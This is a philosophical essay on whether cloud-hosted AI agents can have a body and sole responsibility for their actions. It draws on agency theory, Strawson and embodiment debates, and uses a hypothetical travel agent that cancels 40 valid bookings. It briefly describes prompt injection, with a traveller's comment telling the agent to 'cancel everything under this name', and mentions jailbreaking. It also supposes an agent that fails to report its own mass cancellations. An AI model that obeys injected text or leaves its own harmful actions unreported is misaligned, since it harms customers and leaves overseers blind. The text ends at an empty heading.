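# Can a cloud-hosted AI agent have a body and sole responsibility for its actions?

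## What the question asks and how a hosted agent runs

A human agent has one body and lives one continuous life, which helps other people hold that person to account. Suppose a clerk at a travel firm cancels the wrong booking. The firm can find out who sat at the desk, and the manager can ask that same person for an explanation on Monday. This takes no theory of identity, because the firm can recognise the clerk by their body. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a critique of treating AI agents as ordinary agents, write that physical embodiment and a unified mind anchor human identity. Body and mind let an observer pick out an agent and recognise it again later.

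A hosted agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that carries out tasks while running on a provider's servers. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies now use hosted agents to write software, deal with customers and change bookings. Some of the agents' actions cause harm, which raises the question of whether an agent could be responsible for that harm as a human clerk could be.

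The question has two parts: whether the agent has a body, and whether it alone is responsible for its actions. Either could be true without the other. Two burglars who commit a theft together each have a body but share the responsibility. A company has no body in the sense that a person does, yet courts fine companies, and sometimes the company is the only party that pays. Perrier and Bennett say that stable institutional practices, such as the law, do for a corporation what the body does for a human being.

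So proving that hosted agents lack bodies would not settle whether they can be solely responsible for their actions, and putting a model into a robot would not by itself make it answerable for anything. The two claims are connected in one respect, because a body lets other people find whoever acted and direct the consequences at that party alone. A hosted agent would need something else that makes this possible, and whether it has that depends on how it runs.

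### One token at a time

Every hosted agent runs on a model, which consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights in training, and they stay fixed while the agent works. Before text reaches the model, software splits it into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and converts them into integers.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a language model processes a token. The model maps the token to a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two layers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second layer combines and enriches the information at that position. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from those probabilities. One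 trip through the stack is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the server adds each new token to the text and runs another pass. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

Attention reuses work done on earlier tokens. For each token, every attention head (one of many small units in the attention layer) computes a key, which serves as an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself. The server stores these pairs in the KV cache. For a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes in the values in proportion to how well their keys match. In Llama 3 70B, which Beckmann and Butlin estimate is at most a twentieth the size of the leading systems, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions. That makes 64,000 separate channels of 128 numbers each,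 or about eight million numbers for one token.

This is the closest thing a conversation has to a running inner state. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that the server can suspend it after any token, use its chips for something else, and resume after any delay without changing the output. An animal's brain can't be paused like this because it has to keep pace with the world, as a child's does when catching a ball. Shanahan was describing chatbots without tools, though, and the point is weaker for a model that acts on things outside the conversation. If an agent lists some bookings and is paused for an hour before it starts cancelling them, the pause won't change the text it produces, but the bookings may have changed in the meantime.

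### The loop that makes an agent

A model on its own only produces text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, has to carry out any action, such as a cancellation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing a system message, a list of available tools, the application developer's instructions, a description of the working environment and the user's request. Each item has a label that sets its priority, with system messages ranked highest and the developer's instructions ranked above the user's request. More than one party writes the prompt. In Codex, the server controls the system message, while the program on the customer's side supplies the tools and instructions.

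The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls.

Codex sends the whole history each time, so the server does not have to store anything between requests. Perrier and Bennett regard this statelessness as a main reason why such agents are hard to re-identify. Unless someone puts the earlier text back into the prompt, the model has no access to what it promised or decided before. Every model also has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in one call. When a conversation approaches a set limit, Codex compacts it, replacing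 the history with a shorter list of items. Compaction can lose important details, such as a warning from the first hour of a job ("leave the group bookings alone").

Codex can run its loop on the user's own computer and call a remote model. In a fully hosted agent, the loop also runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such service with three parts: the harness, a sandbox where the agent runs code and edits files, and a session, a log of everything that has happened. Anthropic's engineers first put all three in one container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. They then separated the parts. Now, if a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call and the model can request a new sandbox. The agent can also write notes to memory files, which later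 sessions can read. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent.

The harness and the sandbox are easy to replace, so the log is the only working part that has to be preserved.

### Where the work happens

The hardware is no easier to identify. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's models are too large for one chip, so it splits each model across tens of chips or more, and it runs them on hardware from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. A single chip can also work on many conversations in parallel, which Beckmann and Butlin call multi-tenancy. A physical instance, meaning particular hardware running the model over a given period, therefore rarely corresponds to one agent doing one job.

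Requests in the same conversation may also run in different places. Under AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, an option on Amazon's cloud that covers agents as well as single requests, a request made in one region may run in a data centre anywhere in the company's supported commercial network. Customers pay roughly 10 per cent less than for routing within one geography, and the log entries stay in the region where the request began. Anthropic, by contrast, describes its own routing as "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests will probably return to the server that handled the earlier one.

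The machine that handles a request is not supposed to affect the answer, and it usually doesn't. For some weeks in August and September 2025 it did, which is why Anthropic wrote its postmortem. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of the requests to one model. Some users were affected more than others because sticky routing kept sending their conversations back to the wrong server. Another fault, on servers with Google's chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Neither fault was in the model's weights, so whoever runs the servers can change what an agent does without changing its model or instructions.

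When a conversation changes servers, the new server needs the cached keys and values. Copying them takes a lot of resources, so the usual practice, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, is to rebuild the cache by feeding the transcript through the model again. If the model and transcript are the same, the rebuilt cache is almost identical to the original. A different model can't use the first model's keys and values, so it has only the transcript to work from and builds a different cache.

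The model can change in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* (August 2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly by the difficulty of the request. OpenAI has since limited this routing on its Plus and Pro plans, where the "Instant" setting no longer automatically switches to a reasoning model for hard questions, although ChatGPT can still switch for safety. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) announced a setting that picks among OpenAI and Anthropic models by availability and the complexity of the request, so two replies in one conversation can come from rival companies' models.

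Safety checks also cause model switches. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a check blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the system can re-run it on an Opus model in the same conversation, with a notice to the user. Anthropic's apps do this by default, but customers who build on its API have to turn it on. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing objectionable.

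A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation or task, regardless of which hardware runs each step. A thread is a sequence of virtual instances, possibly of different models, each taking over the context of the one before. Models, hardware, instances and threads have all been considered as candidates for what the agent is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours an entity tied to the thread.

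Finally, many copies of an agent can run at once. On Anthropic's service, running more agents means starting more harnesses that all call the same weights. A deployer can divide a job among identical copies, or give an agent a tool that opens new sessions, which lets it start copies of itself. The copies don't share memories, as Shanahan notes of concurrent chatbot instances, so one copy learns what another has done only through a shared file or a message.

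### Four kinds of responsibility, and forty bookings

"Responsible" has several senses. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, whether or not they deserve blame, as when the travel firm's clerk faints onto the keyboard and cancels a booking. Someone is morally responsible for an action if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, as it would be if the clerk had cancelled the booking out of spite but not if the clerk had fainted.

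Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The clerk's manager may owe the directors an explanation of how the office was run, even if the manager never saw the booking. Liability means being legally required to compensate for a harm or subject to a penalty for it. The firm may owe the traveller a refund although nobody in the office did anything wrong. All four can fall on one party or on several, and how they are divided is a separate question. They also require some way of identifying who acted. Beckmann and Butlin remark that people hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others.

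Something close to the clerk's mistake has already happened with an AI agent. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a travel blog post, reports a complaint from a passenger who asked Delta's AI Concierge to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The agent confirmed that the return remained booked, but the refund record lists both flights as cancelled. Delta's staff reportedly told her that a new one-way ticket would cost nearly twice as much. This is one passenger's account, though she posted the receipt. The post suggests that either the agent submitted a cancellation for the whole ticket or Delta's systems interpreted a narrower request that way. Even the cause is therefore uncertain, though the case involves only one ticket and, as far as anyone knows, one agent.

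In a hypothetical case, a travel firm (the deployer) uses a hosted agent to manage its reservations. A developer trained the model, and a cloud host runs it in its data centres. The firm has given the agent permission to cancel bookings, and an employee (the user) tells it to find and cancel duplicates. Three copies of the agent, with the same weights and instructions, each take a share of the list, and successive steps of their work run in different data centres. They compile a batch of cancellations, and the employee approves it without reading it. The copies then cancel the bookings, 40 of which are valid.

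The agent acted on the firm's behalf throughout, so the firm is its principal. By the time the first stranded traveller phones, the three copies have finished. The chips that ran them are processing other customers' requests, and the cached keys and values are probably gone. The session logs still exist and show which copy cancelled which booking. The weights also remain, and other companies' agents are running on them.

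## What makes something an agent

Engineers call the travel firm's system an agent because it runs a model in a loop with access to tools. Philosophers usually require more, because they count only some of what a system does as action. The clerk who fainted onto the keyboard cancelled a booking but did not act in this sense. If the hosted agent's cancellations were like the clerk's, it would make no sense to ask whether the agent was solely or jointly responsible for them.

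Philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on how to define agency. They use four standards, and a cloud-hosted agent does well on some and badly on others.

### Beliefs and goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set the easiest standard to meet. He called something an intentional system if describing it as having beliefs, goals and other mental states explains or predicts its behaviour (Ward, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, 2025). Someone who takes this "intentional stance" uses such terms because they are useful, without first settling what goes on inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) equate being an agent with having beliefs, desires and intentions. If language models have them, people can explain a model's behaviour the way they already explain that of humans and animals.

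This stance works well for the travel firm's agent. Suppose an observer knows that the agent wants to remove duplicates and that it believes two bookings under the name Garcia are for the same trip. The observer can predict, without knowing the model's weights, that the agent will ask to cancel one of them. The stance also explains mistakes. If the two Garcias are a father and daughter, the agent's false belief explains the wrong cancellation far better than a printout of the model's calculations would.

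On this view, agency comes in degrees because usefulness does. Ward measures it by how robustly a system adapts its behaviour, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program pursues its goal very well, but only in chess. Language models can handle many more situations, but they sometimes behave differently because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. If the reservations agent stopped cancelling duplicates whenever the names were in capitals, thinking of it as wanting the duplicates gone would no longer be very useful.

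Representationalist philosophers don't think prediction is enough, because they hold that a system believes something only if it represents it internally in the right way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine language models' internal representations as well as their dispositions to act.

Chalmers avoids this dispute by calling the language models people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists use the same definition as a theory of belief. As Congdon points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, so people can use the word without accepting that models really believe anything. Congdon gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which seems to quasi-desire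 to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

One complaint about the prefix "quasi-" is that it makes a model's beliefs sound like weaker versions of human ones, when the differences are specific and vary with the context. A clerk who knows at nine that the group bookings must stay will normally still know it at noon, but a hosted agent can lose this information when the harness compacts its history. Anyone who reads "quasi-belief" as "almost a belief" won't expect that. Chalmers answers that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour. He thinks current models have this core, even if they are too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there. This is a fair defence of the word, but it is less help to a firm deciding how far to trust its agent, because nobody can tell in advance where the consistent core ends.

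None of this requires a body. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) rejects the standard but explains well why a body makes no difference to it. Someone who reads a forecast of rain can infer that they need an umbrella without having seen a cloud, and a language model can make the same inference from the same text. The model can't pick up the umbrella, but it can tell someone else to.

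### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros prefer a standard from enactivism, which explains minds through a living being's activity in its surroundings. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they share the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. It argues that an agent must meet three conditions drawn from this idea: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

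Individuality means that a system itself creates the boundary between it and its environment. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. So an agent must be able to mark itself off. A living cell does this, because its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

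Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does. This is harder to define than it looks. An agent doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way. The 2009 paper's solution is that an agent can change the terms on which it interacts with the world. With S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment, the paper writes:

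dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. The third breaks the symmetry because, for some interval T, the system's own state alters p, which is part of Q. When the diver's muscles push off from the rock, p changes and free fall replaces solid ground. The dive is still the diver's action, even though gravity does nearly all the work after that.

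Normativity means that an outcome can be a success or a failure for the system itself. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but they are not actions because they serve none of that person's goals. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but it is the mother who acts. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all the conditions because it makes its own membrane, powers its own movement and needs the sugar to survive.

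Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail on individuality and normativity and partly fail on asymmetry. On individuality, people build and maintain the model, and its own activity neither produces nor affects it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the model is a fixed set of operations and the hardware isn't affected by what it processes. On normativity, nothing is at stake for the model. Its developers chose the measure of error used in training, and it detects mistakes only when prompted to look for them. On asymmetry, they argue that a model only reacts to prompts, but concede that memory and tools let it change how it reacts. They compare a language model to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

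Tools and long-running tasks change the verdict on asymmetry most. When the reservations agent cancels a booking, it changes the data it will read at the next step. Late in a long job, the agent is responding to much of its own earlier work. An employee still has to start the job, but once it is running, the agent alters the conditions of its interaction with its environment much as the third equation requires.

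The point about unnoticed mistakes is also weaker now, because the model can try something else after a failed tool call without a person stepping in. But the standard of success still comes from outside the agent. It tries again because a developer trained it to finish tasks and an employee gave it this one.

Individuality hardly changes, because the provider's software replaces a hosted agent's sandboxes and would do so even if the agent's work was terrible. This replacement, along with the agent's ability to start copies of itself, is only a little like a cell replacing its parts. If the travel firm's agent cancels 40 valid bookings, the firm loses money but the agent is unaffected. An agent that had to earn the money for its own servers, and stopped running if it didn't, would be closer to the bacterium.

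This standard comes closest of the four to requiring a body, but the body need not be biological. Barandiaran and colleagues state that their definition is not restricted to living organisms, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a self-sustaining network of habits can also form an individual. An ordinary mechanical body isn't enough. People treat a robot as one thing because its parts hold together and it does a job its designers find useful, but the robot did not make itself one thing. The travel firm's model would therefore still fail the individuality condition if it were installed in a robot.

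### Finding the same agent twice

Perrier and Bennett set four conditions that they consider necessary but not sufficient for agency. The conditions concern whether an observer can tell one agent from another and recognise it later. An agent is identifiable if the observer can say, at a given moment, what belongs to it and what doesn't. It has continuity if it remains the same agent throughout one run, even as it changes, and persistence if it remains the same agent from one run to another. It is consistent if descriptions of it don't contradict each other and its actions fit its aims.

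They argue that four features of language models put the conditions at risk. Statelessness, the model's lack of memory between calls, threatens continuity and persistence. Random sampling makes it hard to tell a stable trait from chance. Sensitivity to wording means that a small change in the prompt can alter the agent's goals or plans. People exploit this when they "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that its safeguards fail. Finally, because the model works only through text, the agent's job description, the user's wishes and the state of the world all reach it as tokens. An observer who has only that text will struggle to separate the agent from its environment.

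In their view, memory, tools and planning help only partly. Memory is just more text in the prompt, and if two agents share a model and some of their memory, it isn't clear whether they are two agents or one. Tool calls leave records, but several agents may use the same tools. A written plan can fail after one contradictory token.

Perrier and Bennett's argument from statelessness is much weaker for an agent that keeps a log and works for hours, because the log grows throughout the job and every step depends on it. They themselves describe these agents as a model plus the memory and tools around it, so it matters little that the model alone would forget. A clerk who writes everything in a notebook is still one clerk. But unlike the clerk, who would still be there if someone burned the notebook, an agent that lost its log would have nothing left to connect it to its earlier work.

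Random sampling causes more trouble between runs than within one. Once the software has drawn a token, that token goes into the record and every later step builds on it. The agent could have acted differently at that point, as a human clerk could. But if the firm gives the same doubtful booking to all three copies, and two keep it while the third cancels it, then "the agent" has no single response to such a booking, and we can say only how often it would keep or cancel one.

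Sensitivity to wording is still just as much of a problem, and long jobs may make it worse because more text enters the prompt. A traveller might type "cancel everything under this name" in a comments field, and the agent would read it in the same prompt as the employee's instructions. Perrier and Bennett mention such attacks, known as prompt injection.

Critics may reply that people and companies also change and are still considered agents. Perrier and Bennett answer that a language model agent has nothing like a body or the law to keep its identity stable, and they suspect that making one more stable would also make it less versatile. But they accept that the seriousness of the problem is largely an empirical question, and they propose measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. The reservations agent might pass such a test over one morning's job but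 fail it over a year in which the firm replaced its model, instructions and memory. It would resemble a company more than a clerk, because it could pass without a body if somebody kept good records.

### Agency as a status

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology. It treats agency as a status that people grant to others, and rejects the idea that it is a property an individual system has more or less of. The status has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame an agent, ask for its reasons, recognise its right to act and hold it to its duties.

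Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research with this scheme. All six included control and purposeful design. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, a multi-agent systems researcher, included any part of accountability, because he expected an agent to return favours.

They also see a commercial motive in talk of AI agency. If the public accepts that a product is an agent, its maker can blame the product when something goes wrong, a tactic they call "agency washing". The travel firm would be trying this if it told a stranded customer only that the AI had cancelled the flight. But the motive doesn't show that the description is false. An employer has a motive to blame a clerk for a mistake even when the clerk did make it. And the firm can still be responsible if the system is an agent, because two parties can share responsibility for one action.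 The criticism is strongest against a company that advertises its product's independence and then arranges for nobody to be accountable for what the product does.

Timaite and Castelle suggest that everyday users ask themselves whether they would blame or praise the agent, whether it can truly answer for what it did, and whether they would accept a gift from it and feel obliged to give something back. They expect at least some of these questions to sound absurd. Blame seems pointless because models don't keep learning from use, and the explanations they give afterwards may have little to do with what produced the output.

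Memory weakens the point about blame, since the firm can put a reprimand in a memory file that later sessions will read. It does little to make the agent answerable. A new copy that reads the log and explains the 40 cancellations is interpreting a record, which a rival company's model could also do. According to Timaite and Castelle, the question about gifts is partly about the lack of a lasting body. Their definition doesn't require one, but it may be easier to feel obliged to someone who will be there next week.

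Barandiaran and Almendros object to letting social convention determine what a system is. On their view, a thermostat wouldn't become an agent even if everybody treated it as one. But Timaite and Castelle can point to California, which granted driverless cars a limited licence to act on the roads and later revoked it. Convention can determine who has to explain why a booking was cancelled, but not whether the reservations agent had a goal when it cancelled it.

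### Agents that are not persons

Something can be an agent without being much like a person. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes agency as seven capacities that come in degrees. An agent represents its environment, has goals, works out which behaviour is likely to serve them, makes decisions, plans and monitors its progress, learns from the results, and does all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room both rank low on these capacities, but Chai and Railton are willing to call them agents.

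The reservations agent would rate far above the vacuum cleaner on planning. It would rate lower on independence, because people set its final goals and it works out only the steps towards them. Chai and Railton place robots at one end of a range and digital agents, such as those that write software, at the other. Digital agents are among the most commercially mature, while robots are still largely in research and early deployment. Having a body therefore distinguishes types of agent but is not required for being an agent.

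Ward treats agency as the first of three necessary conditions for personhood. The second is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, which a person must also use in communicating through language. A dog that scratches at the door to get its owner out of a chair, and then takes the chair, may have some theory of mind, but it can't use language. The third condition is self-awareness, which Ward divides into knowing facts about oneself, recognising that they apply to oneself, learning about oneself by introspection, and reflecting on one's own aims in a way that can change them. A hosted agent might know that reservation systems should report large cancellations to a manager but not report its own because it hasn't recognised that it is such a system.

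Ward found the evidence mixed. Language models sometimes beat humans on tests of theory of mind, but their scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked about themselves, they did better than chance but significantly worse than people. Ward knew of no test for the kind of reflection that changes one's aims. These results come from models that were current in 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

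Chai and Railton argue that an AI agent could be accountable without being a person in this sense. They believe such agents lack a unified self, but so do corporations, which governments fine, decertify and break up. They think something can be accountable in this way if it can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and be affected by benefits and harms. The reservations agent arguably meets all of these conditions except the last, since it is not obvious what it could gain or lose.

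Ward leaves open whether a person also needs a body and, if so, whether a virtual one would do. A body may matter because it helps an animal distinguish the effects of its own movements from everything else that happens, and so learn where it ends and the world begins. A hosted agent gets some information like this when a tool reports what a command did. But if a booking has disappeared from a list and the agent has lost its record of the command, it can't tell from the list whether it or another copy cancelled the booking.

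## Whether an agent needs a body

"Having a body" can mean four things, and a hosted agent might have a body in one sense but not the others. A body can be a living organism, which feeds itself, heals and eventually dies. It can be whatever lets an agent continually sense the world, move something in it and sense the result. It can be a bounded thing in one place that people can point at and recognise later. Finally, having a body can mean experiencing it as one's own.

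The travel firm's clerk has a body in all four senses, which usually occur together in ordinary life. But a completely paralysed patient can no longer move anything, though visitors can still find the patient in bed 12. Ownership can also be separated from the other three senses. Ma's *Embodiment without Body* describes the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand and the person's hidden real hand in the same rhythm. People can come to feel strongly that the fake hand is theirs.

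Ma divides ownership into two kinds. An agent has functional ownership of a body if it behaves as though the body were its own, for instance by distinguishing the body from its surroundings and adapting to damage. Phenomenal ownership is the feeling that the body is "mine", which requires consciousness. A robot could have only functional ownership if, for example, it limped to spare a broken leg but felt nothing.

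When Shanahan calls chatbots disembodied, he doesn't mean that they are immaterial, since they run on computers in data centres. He means that they do not interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatial world through a body confined to one part of it. His definition combines the loop with the bounded place, but a hosted agent can have one without the other:

| Sense of "body" | Server | Software environment | Rented robot |
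|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism | No | No | No |
| Loop of sensing and acting | No | Yes, through tool calls and their results | Yes, through cameras and motors |
| One bounded place | Yes, but many agents share it | No, only an address | Yes, while the rental lasts |
| Ownership | No | Functional at most | Functional; nobody knows how to test for the feeling |

The server is a poor candidate for the reservations agent's body because, although it is a physical object, the agent doesn't perceive the world from it or move it around. The software environment lets the agent act and see the results. For example, it can cancel a booking, read the list again and find one fewer entry. But the environment doesn't give the agent a physical location. A rented robot would provide both feedback and a location, although the firm could transfer control of the robot to a different agent overnight.

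### Picking out a person

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the best-known argument that people need bodies to identify one another, in *Individuals* (1959). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he began with how speakers refer to things. A speaker can point to something in view or describe something that isn't, but a description such as "Garcia's red suitcase" may fit two things, because another traveller called Garcia could also have a red suitcase. To rule out duplicates, the speaker has to relate the thing to the present scene by place and time. Because people move about, they also have to recognise things they have met before. Strawson concluded that bodies, in a broad sense that includes suitcases, are the basic things people refer to. We identify other things through them, such as a fire by the house it is in and a pain by the person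 who has it.

His argument about persons has three premises, which Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, sets out in detail:

1. People can ascribe experiences to themselves only if they can ascribe them to others.
2. They can ascribe experiences to others only if they can pick out other subjects of experience.
3. They cannot pick out other subjects if they have nothing to go on except those subjects' experiences.

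It follows that if persons were pure minds, nobody could say of anyone, even themselves, that they were in pain. Strawson therefore held that a person is a single thing with both physical and mental features. He based the opening premise on the claim that a phrase like "is in pain" must be able to apply to any number of individuals. He based the last premise on his account of reference, in which picking something out depends on its position in space, and a pure mind has none. He also denied that a mind could be picked out as the one connected to a particular body, because nothing in the idea of a pure mind limits each body to one: "Uniqueness of the body does not guarantee uniqueness of the Cartesian soul."

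The idea of several human minds sharing a body is far-fetched, but sharing is normal in a data centre because one chip can work on many conversations at once. The phrase "the agent running on that chip" may therefore not identify any one agent, for the reason Strawson gave.

In *The Concept of a Person*, Ayer (1963) attacked the opening premise. He imagined a child who grows up without human contact, among automata that cry out when hit and answer simple questions. A voice from a loudspeaker teaches the child to talk and refers to the automata as if they were conscious. The child learns to say "I am hungry" correctly, but he is wrong every time he says that one of the automata is in pain. So people can ascribe experiences to themselves without ever succeeding in ascribing them to others.

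This is a good objection to Strawson's further claim that we can't be generally mistaken about other minds, but it is weaker against the argument about bodies. On Latta's reading, the opening premise requires only that people know when it would be correct to ascribe an experience to someone else, and the child does know this. The child also tells the automata apart by their bodies. Ayer himself leaned towards the view that personal identity depends on the body, because he thought memory alone could not tie a person's experiences together.

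A better reply to Strawson's argument is that a hosted agent can be identified through its relation to other things. Latta points out that such a relation can give a thing a unique position, as when a piece of land is the only one a certain man owns. The firm can pick out one copy of its agent as the session that an employee opened from the front desk at 9.02 and that cancelled the Garcia booking. This identification depends on the employee and the desk having bodies, but not on the agent having one. Strawson even thought that a creature with only hearing might keep track of separate sounds by relating them to a continuous "master sound", much as we keep track of things by their positions in space. A session log similarly puts each action in order and assigns it to one copy.

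He also allowed that a person might survive the death of the body as a "former person", who remains a distinct individual because they once had a body. A hosted agent could not qualify, because it never had one. The argument concerns subjects of experience, which hosted agents may not be. Only the need for some link to things in space and time applies to them, and a well-kept log provides that link.

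### Human beings as animals

Olson (2019) points out in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that where there is thought, there must be a thinker. His answer for human beings is animalism, the view that each of us is a living organism. The usual argument for it starts with the human animal sitting in the clerk's chair. That animal has a healthy human brain, so it thinks. But there is only one thinker in the chair, so the clerk must be the animal. Anyone who disagrees has to accept that two thinkers are sitting there, or explain why the animal can't think.

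The best reply denies that the animal thinks. Suppose Tom and Dick exchange brains. The man with Dick's old body will say he is Tom and recount Tom's childhood. If he is right, Tom has been separated from his old animal, so a person and an animal can be separated even if they normally share every atom. In a pair of papers by Sydney Shoemaker and Galen Strawson, Shoemaker argues that when we describe the person and the animal in the same physical terms, we ascribe different properties to them, because they continue to exist under different conditions. In his view, only the person has the physical properties that determine thoughts.

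That avoids the second thinker, but it would be odd if an animal with a working brain couldn't think with it. One can reject animalism without believing in souls. Corcoran (2020), in *Persons, Bodies and Consciousness, Oh My!!!*, holds that human persons are wholly physical but are not the same things as their bodies.

Even if human beings are animals, as animalism holds, other agents might not be. The data centre contains no animal for the reservations agent to be identical with. Olson has a different worry about AI. He finds no satisfying answer to what the thinker would be if a program made a computer intelligent. It could be the computer, a part of it, the program or something else.

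### Knowing by moving

Supporters of embodied cognition do make a claim about minds in general. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that the body is what a person perceives from and acts with, not just another object they perceive. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch brought this idea into cognitive science in *The Embodied Mind*, which helped found the enactivism described in the previous section. Their reasoning is roughly that understanding the world is, at bottom, knowing how to deal with it, as someone understands a cup by knowing how to pick it up. Creatures gain this know-how by moving and sensing what changes, which requires a body. On this reasoning, a system without a body can't understand what its own words are about.

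Recent work on robots casts doubt on the claim that an agent has to gain its know-how by moving. Isola (2026) writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that researchers thought language models were too slow to control robots and understood space and cause and effect too poorly, but that these limits are starting to disappear with newer models such as Fable and Astra. These models run in the cloud without special tuning for the robots they control, so if one can move a cup, it didn't learn to do so through experience in that robot's body.

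A defender could answer that the model's know-how still comes from bodies, because people with bodies wrote the text it learned from. That may be true, but it would mean an agent can inherit know-how without having a body of its own. Ayer made a similar point against the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who had argued that people come to see themselves as objects among other objects by feeling things resist their movements. Ayer wrote that even if people acquire the idea of their own identity this way, that doesn't tell us what the identity consists in.

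One could also accept that minds need a loop but argue that chatbots already have one that includes people. Siddharth Chaturvedi's Donders Institute blog post, *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?*, calls this "proxy embodiment". A chatbot suggests something, a user acts on it, the world changes, and some record of the change ends up in the next model's training data. Users serve as the chatbot's senses and limbs, though much more slowly than eyes and hands would.

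There are two problems with this. The loop doesn't return to where it started, because the conversation in which the chatbot gave the advice may be long over when a later model trains on the result. And a user, unlike a hand, can refuse. The employee who approved the 40 cancellations without reading them could have read them, and calling that employee the agent's hand would exclude someone who might be to blame. Chaturvedi also cites the theory of the extended mind, according to which a notebook can become part of the mind of a person who relies on it. But that theory would make the chatbot part of the user, rather than making the user part of the chatbot.

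For an agent with tools, the loop no longer depends on users in this way. The reservations agent receives the result of its cancellation within seconds, in the same session.

### Life without a body

Shanahan accepts that chatbots lack the foundations on which biological minds develop, but he doesn't rule out talking about them as having selves. People have always spoken of ghosts, angels and gods without much difficulty, and Thomas Aquinas wrote a detailed philosophical treatise on angels. But words like "conscious" got their meaning among humans living together in a shared world. Shanahan therefore asks what sort of self we could coherently describe, without assuming there is a hidden fact to discover.

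If a language model had experiences, its experience of time would be odd. What an animal sees now usually resembles what it saw a moment ago, so changes stand out. Successive tokens don't resemble each other in this way. Shanahan compares human experience to a string of pearls that differ only slightly, and a language model's hypothetical experience to a necklace of beads in random colours. But a model steering a robot would receive a stream of camera images, most of them much like the last.

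It is also unclear what a chatbot's "I" refers to. A human's "I" can reasonably be taken to refer to a living body. A chatbot has no such body, and Shanahan finds that its "I" refers to different things in different sentences. In "our interaction will help me to improve", it must refer to something that outlasts the conversation, since any improvement will come later, in training. In "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively", it refers to whatever produced the earlier remark in that conversation, and the chatbot can reasonably deny having made remarks that appear in another window. A user can also copy a transcript, edit it, merge it with another and continue with a different model, which no one can do to a person. Shanahan concludes that we don't have to choose one referent, because no candidate exists independently of how we talk about it.

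This attitude is sensible for a chatbot's use of "I", but it is less satisfactory for the stranded travellers, who need to know who or what cancelled their flights.

### A brain in Houston and a robot on a lead

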